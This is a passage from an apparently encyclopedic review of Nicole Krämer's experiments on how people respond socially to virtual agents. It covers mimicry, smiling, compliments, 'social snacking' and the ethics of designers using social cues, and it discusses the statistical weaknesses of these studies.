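It also suggests that some of these effects reflect sensible conclusions about the program rather than a failure to react socially. People may give a program less credit for empathy because they reasonably doubt that it has feelings, or share less money with it because they realize it has no use for money. Ethopoeia is most plausible for reactions that don't depend on such conclusions, like taking turns, adapting one's wording and answering a personal question.

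### Krämer's later explanation

The research plan that Krämer and Bente revisited in 2021 did not include belief about who controls the agent as a variable. That year, Kopp and Krämer moved the question from single cues to how conversation works. They argue that conversation depends on two abilities. Mentalizing is working out what the other person believes, wants and feels. Joint co-construction is building a shared understanding together in small steps and correcting it along the way. Research on twelve languages found that people stop to repair a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes.

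Krämer had already written about mentalizing in an earlier book chapter, *Theory of mind as a theoretical prerequisite to model communication*. She argued that virtual humans might benefit from a theory of mind, the ability to understand others through their beliefs and goals.

Kopp and Krämer distinguish three levels at which partners coordinate, by checking whether they have each other's attention, whether they understand each other, and whether their goals agree. A bored person on the telephone can coordinate only at the first level, by making agreeable noises at the right moments, and still leave the caller with the illusion of being understood.

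The Rapport Agent is a listener of this kind. Its nods increased mutual awareness in 2010 but had no detectable effect on mutual understanding, empathy or the feeling of connection. The groups were so small that this is only suggestive, but it explains the pattern better than a simple count of social cues, which would imply some improvement in all four.

Kopp and Krämer also limit the bold claim in the title of the 2010 paper. They expect people to show normal social behaviour towards machines at the basic level of mutual understanding, but write that there will always be differences in building relationships, and probably should be. Kleinert and colleagues' experiment on closeness supports this distinction, because the label affected the bond between partners.

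Their technical forecast has fared worse. They wrote that no system could hold a half-decent conversation, and doubted that models trained on large amounts of data would manage the give and take of human communication even in ten years. Within five years, a language model was creating more closeness than humans did in typed conversation. But their argument was mainly about speech, and typed exchanges do not test its interruptions and moment-by-moment feedback.

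Wallis (2021), in *Mind Reading at Work*, agrees with them about the problem but not the remedy. He argues that cooperation does not require common ground, the knowledge that partners share and know that they share. He would build instead on situated action, in which a system responds to its immediate circumstances without first working out what its partner is thinking. The Rapport Agent, a very simple version of this, had no model of the speaker's mind, but people still told it about the biggest disappointments of their lives. However, the experimenters had instructed them not to ask it any questions.

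## How an agent's behaviour shapes impressions and meets social needs

The two versions of the Rapport Agent differed only in a few nods, but people thought the one that nodded was weaker. Krämer learned to isolate movements this small through her work with computer animation in Cologne. This is harder with a human actor, because one who raises his eyebrows on instruction will probably also change his gaze or tone of voice, and his own face, age and sex are part of every scene.

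Animation avoids both problems, but it is useful only if people judge the figure much as they would judge the person it copies. The Cologne group recorded a person's movements as a series of body positions over time. *Digital representation and experimental simulation of nonverbal behavior* describes the group's software, which converted these codes into the joint angles that animation programs use, and back again. To test the method, Bente, Petersen, Krämer and de Ruiter, in *Transcript-based computer animation of movement* (2001), compared the impressions people formed from videos of two people interacting with those from animations of the same behaviour.

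The University of Duisburg-Essen's *Nonverbal Communication* describes a related study of politicians. Researchers transcribed how various politicians moved on American and French television news, then had a single animated puppet repeat the movements. People saw nearly the same personality in the puppet as in the politician. Since the puppet was the same for every politician, the movements must have created most of the impression.

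The people in that study only watched. In her later experiments, Krämer had participants talk to the figure, which is closer to how people use agents but gives the experimenter somewhat less control, because Max's replies depend on what each participant says and no two conversations are quite the same.

### Scratching and raised eyebrows

Krämer, Simons and Kopp (2007), in *The Effects of an Embodied Conversational Agent´s Nonverbal Behavior*, varied whether Max touched itself and whether it raised its eyebrows. In the self-touching versions, Max scratched its cheek, side, belly or the area below its neck every 23 seconds on average, or about 28 times in a typical conversation. In the eyebrow-raising versions, it raised its eyebrows at random on half of the stressed points in its speech. Each participant saw both movements, only one or neither. Max's other gestures, expressions and head movements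 were equally frequent in all four versions.

Fifty people aged 15 to 72 took part, ten at the Paderborn museum and forty in a laboratory in Bielefeld. They made small talk with Max for about ten minutes and played a game in which it tried to guess an animal they had chosen. The researchers told them the study was about whether Max suited certain applications, so that they would not watch its movements. Afterwards, they rated their feelings on 20 items and Max's character on 34 pairs of opposites, such as "warmhearted" and "cold", and answered questions about the conversation as a whole.

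Participants generally enjoyed talking to Max, though they found the agent wooden, artificial and incompetent, yet rather dominant. Scratching made Max seem warmer, with an average rating of 2.95 compared with 4.21 on a seven-point scale where 1 is warmest (p = .002). It also made Max seem more natural and more committed, but more aggressive. Raised eyebrows made Max seem colder, stiffer and less natural, and participants who saw them felt more tired and nervous.

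Scratching did not significantly change any of the feelings people reported. The result closest to significance was that people felt more nervous (p = .057). Krämer and her colleagues' summary, that self-touching has a positive effect on users' experiences and evaluations, therefore overstates the result for experiences.

The two movements also influenced each other's effects:

| | Neither | Scratching only | Eyebrows only | Both |
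|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max seemed attentive (1) or diverted (7) | 1.64 | 3.18 | 2.79 | 2.18 |
| Max seemed wooden (1) or animated (7) | 2.64 | 4.30 | 3.07 | 3.00 |
| Participant felt indifferent (1 = no, 5 = yes) | 1.29 | 2.09 | 1.93 | 1.36 |
| Talking to Max was interesting (1 = no, 5 = yes) | 4.00 | 3.36 | 3.43 | 4.27 |

The version of Max that only scratched itself was the most animated of the four and also seemed the least attentive. People might see a man who keeps scratching himself while they talk to him the same way. The version that made neither movement seemed the most wooden and the most attentive. Krämer and colleagues write that people thought Max especially competent in conversation when it made both movements, but in their table, the version that made neither scored best.

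The poor results for eyebrow-raising are hard to explain, since an earlier experiment by Krahmer and colleagues found positive effects. Krämer and her co-authors suggest that the agents in the two experiments were too different, or that the frequency and strength of the movement matter. A simpler reason may be that people raise their eyebrows to mark something as surprising or important, whereas Max raised its eyebrows on random stressed words, whatever they meant.

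All of these differences need some caution because the researchers ran so many tests. They had at least 66 measures, counting 54 ratings of feelings and character and twelve combined scores. They tested each one for an effect of scratching, an effect of eyebrows and an interaction between the two, which makes about 200 tests. About ten would be significant by chance, and the published tables contain nineteen. Ten of the nineteen are effects of the eyebrows, where chance would produce about three, so it is fairly safe to say that the eyebrows had some effect. Only five are effects of scratching, though two of those, for warmth and naturalness, are among the clearest results in the study.

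### Whether people copy an agent

The researchers also filmed the participants to see whether they copied Max's movements, as people often do with each other in conversation. In an experiment by Tanya Chartrand and John Bargh, participants rubbed their faces or shook their feet more when their partner did. Psychologists regard such mimicry as unintentional and impossible to stop, so it is a good test of the automatic reactions that ethopoeia predicts. People may thank a machine out of habit or as a joke, but they are unlikely to mimic its movements for either reason.

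Coders counted how often per minute each participant raised her eyebrows or touched her face, neck or upper body. The touch did not have to match Max's or follow it closely. Neither of Max's movements had a significant effect on either count.

Given this result, Krämer and colleagues wrote that researchers might have overestimated the social effects of agents. Following Sara Kiesler and Lee Sproull, they suggested that people might only behave "as though" the agent were social, rather than apply social rules automatically. They also gave a reason to doubt the result. Speech recognition was too unreliable for the experiment, so a human operator typed in everything the participants said. This delayed each of Max's replies, and a red dot on the screen showed that the system was working in the meantime. Participants may therefore not have felt that they were in a conversation at all.

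The sample was also small. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for something as subtle as mimicry. Participants rarely touched themselves in any version, which left little behaviour to compare.

Six years later, Krämer, Kopp and colleagues tested a different movement, smiling, in *Smile and the world will smile with you* (2013). They had 104 people make small talk with Max for eight minutes. Max did not smile at one group, smiled occasionally at another and smiled often at the third. Participants smiled for longer when Max smiled, but its smiles had no distinct effect on how they evaluated it.

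In 2013, Max's smiling changed how people behaved but not how they evaluated Max, the reverse of the 2007 results for scratching and eyebrow movements. Questionnaires alone would have suggested that smiling made no difference. However, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase in liking, because each group had only about 35 people if the groups were equal in size.

The smile result is also weaker evidence of automatic mimicry than it seems. Unlike a scratch, a smile is a friendly gesture that invites a response, much like a greeting. People may have smiled back at Max out of politeness, or because they found a grinning cartoon figure funny. Politeness would still count as a social reaction under Krämer's definition, but amusement would not necessarily. The timing of the smiles could help distinguish the two, because a polite smile should closely follow Max's, while an amused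 one could come at any point.

### Compliments and cooperation

Friendliness also affected what people said to Max. *Impact of Different Embodied Agent-Feedback on Users´ Behavior* (von der Pütten, Reipen and colleagues, 2009) compared two kinds of feedback among 70 people who each talked with Max for ten minutes. Max expressed its emotional state to one group, including with smiles and compliments, and only indicated to the other whether it had understood. Many people in both groups greeted Max without prompting or waved goodbye, but those who received the emotional feedback complimented Max and said "Thank you!" more often.

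Part of this difference follows almost automatically from the study's design, because the second group received no compliments to say thank you for. The compliments people gave Max are more informative, because nothing in the task required them to follow the human custom of returning praise. The result also does not mean that emotional feedback makes a better agent. Justine Cassell and Kristinn Thórisson had earlier found that people rated an agent as more useful when it managed turns in the conversation than when it only looked confused or smiled.

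How people respond to an agent may depend on who they are as well as on what it does. *With or against Each Other* had 80 students and older people play a prisoner's dilemma with a virtual agent. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. The older participants cooperated more often than the students. Older people may just be more cooperative in general, and a comparison with a human opponent would show whether the difference has anything to do with agents.

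### The need to belong

In *Social snacking with a virtual agent*, Krämer, Lucas and colleagues (2018) studied whether talking with a virtual agent changes how much people want to see others afterwards. They started from the need to belong, the desire for acceptance and close relationships, which is stronger in some people than in others. Wendi Gardner and her colleagues had proposed in 2005 that people without enough company can temporarily satisfy this need with substitutes, which they called "social snacking", by analogy with eating something small between meals.

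Seventy-nine people talked to a virtual agent, which showed socially responsive nonverbal behaviour to some of them but not to others. Afterwards, they reported how much rapport they had felt, how connected they felt to the agent, and how willing they were to take part in social activities. The last measure follows from the snack analogy, because if talking to the agent eases social needs as a snack eases hunger, people should be less willing to take part in social activities afterwards.

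On average, the responsive behaviour did not increase rapport or connectedness. But people with a high need to belong were less willing to engage in social activities when the agent had been responsive. Krämer and her co-authors conclude that a responsive agent can reduce the need for social contact, and that its effects depend on the user's personality.

The effect appeared among the people for whom a substitute should matter most, which supports this explanation. However, the agent could also have put these people off socialising by raising their hopes of company and then disappointing them. A lower wish for company fits both explanations, but they have opposite implications for the user's wellbeing. A stronger feeling of connection to the responsive agent would have favoured the substitute explanation, but the group as a whole showed no such increase.

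The study also compared only a responsive agent with an unresponsive one. It found a difference between them, but it doesn't show that either leaves people less in need of company than an evening alone or a talk with a stranger would. Seventy-nine people is a small sample for detecting an effect that depends on personality. And participants only reported what they were willing to do, so the effect might have faded before they had a chance to see anyone.

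Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or comfort, raise the same issue over months instead of minutes. A survey that finds more loneliness among their users cannot show that the chatbots caused it, because lonely people have more reason to use one. Randomly assigning people to use a chatbot or not would avoid this problem, but the experiment should measure time spent with other people as well as loneliness. If only loneliness fell, the chatbot might be helping people between social contacts, as Gardner's social snacks are supposed to do. If time with other people fell too, the chatbot might be replacing some of that contact. Participants should also know that they are talking to an AI, as users of companions do, because that knowledge reduced closeness in the experiments by Kleinert and colleagues.

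### When designers may use social cues

If a responsive agent makes a lonely person less inclined to see her friends, its design has affected her life outside the conversation. Krämer and Manzeschke discuss the ethics of social reactions to agents in a chapter of *The Handbook on Socially Interactive Agents* (2021). They divide explanations of these reactions into three groups: the reactions are not truly social, they are social and unconscious, or they depend on how much agency people assume the character has.

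The practical consequences depend on which of these explanations is right. If people are only playing along, they can stop when they like, and a designer who adds a smile bears little responsibility for their reactions. If their reactions depend on assumed agency, telling them that they are dealing with a program should help a great deal. But if the reactions are unconscious, telling them will help much less, since they may already know it and react anyway.

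The usual remedy is nevertheless to tell people that a robot is a machine. Under the fourth principle of robotics of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British research council, designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users and should make a robot's machine nature transparent. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We Need to Talk About Deception in Social Robotics*, call this a step in the right direction but want a fuller account of what counts as deception, when it is wrong and who is responsible for it. They cite Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who regard human-like social cues in robots as arguably deceptive in themselves.

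Much of what Krämer observed does not seem to be deception, since the visitors who said goodbye to Max did not need to believe anything false about it. The more serious worry is that agents can influence people without deceiving them, and Krämer and colleagues cited evidence of this in 2007. In one experiment, a virtual character persuaded people more, and they rated it more favourably, when it copied their head movements. In another, women found a text more persuasive when the avatar reading it aloud appeared to look at them the whole time. A label identifying an agent as a computer program does not protect people from the influence of behaviour they do not notice.

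There is also a good case for social cues. *Why Collaborative Robots Must Be Social* argues that robots must understand and produce social signals to work with people. In theory, a robot could use these signals while constantly reminding its partner that it is a machine without feelings. The paper argues that this is impossible in practice, so anyone who wants robots as partners has to accept some cues that could mislead. The argument is more convincing for signals that coordinate the work, such as a glance towards the next object, than for a smile that suggests affection.

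Krämer has also studied the use of agents in teaching. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *Veröffentlichungen des Fachgebiet Sozialpsychologie*, her publications include work on virtual tutors, on a robot rabbit that teaches English vocabulary, and on whether an agent's gender and rapport can improve performance in mathematics. A pupil who wants to learn may well welcome a tutor that keeps her attention, but social cues do not always help. Rickenberg and Reeves found that people were more anxious and did worse at their tasks when an on-screen character appeared to watch them.

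The same list includes a 2003 paper on virtual sales assistants. An agent's nod may keep a customer in an online shop in the same way that it keeps a pupil studying vocabulary, so a rule about which cues designers may use would not distinguish the two cases. A better test is whether users would still accept the cue if they knew why the designer had included it. The pupil probably would, but the customer might not. The lonely person in the 2018 experiment is a harder case, because she might gladly accept the agent's attention and still see less of her friends.
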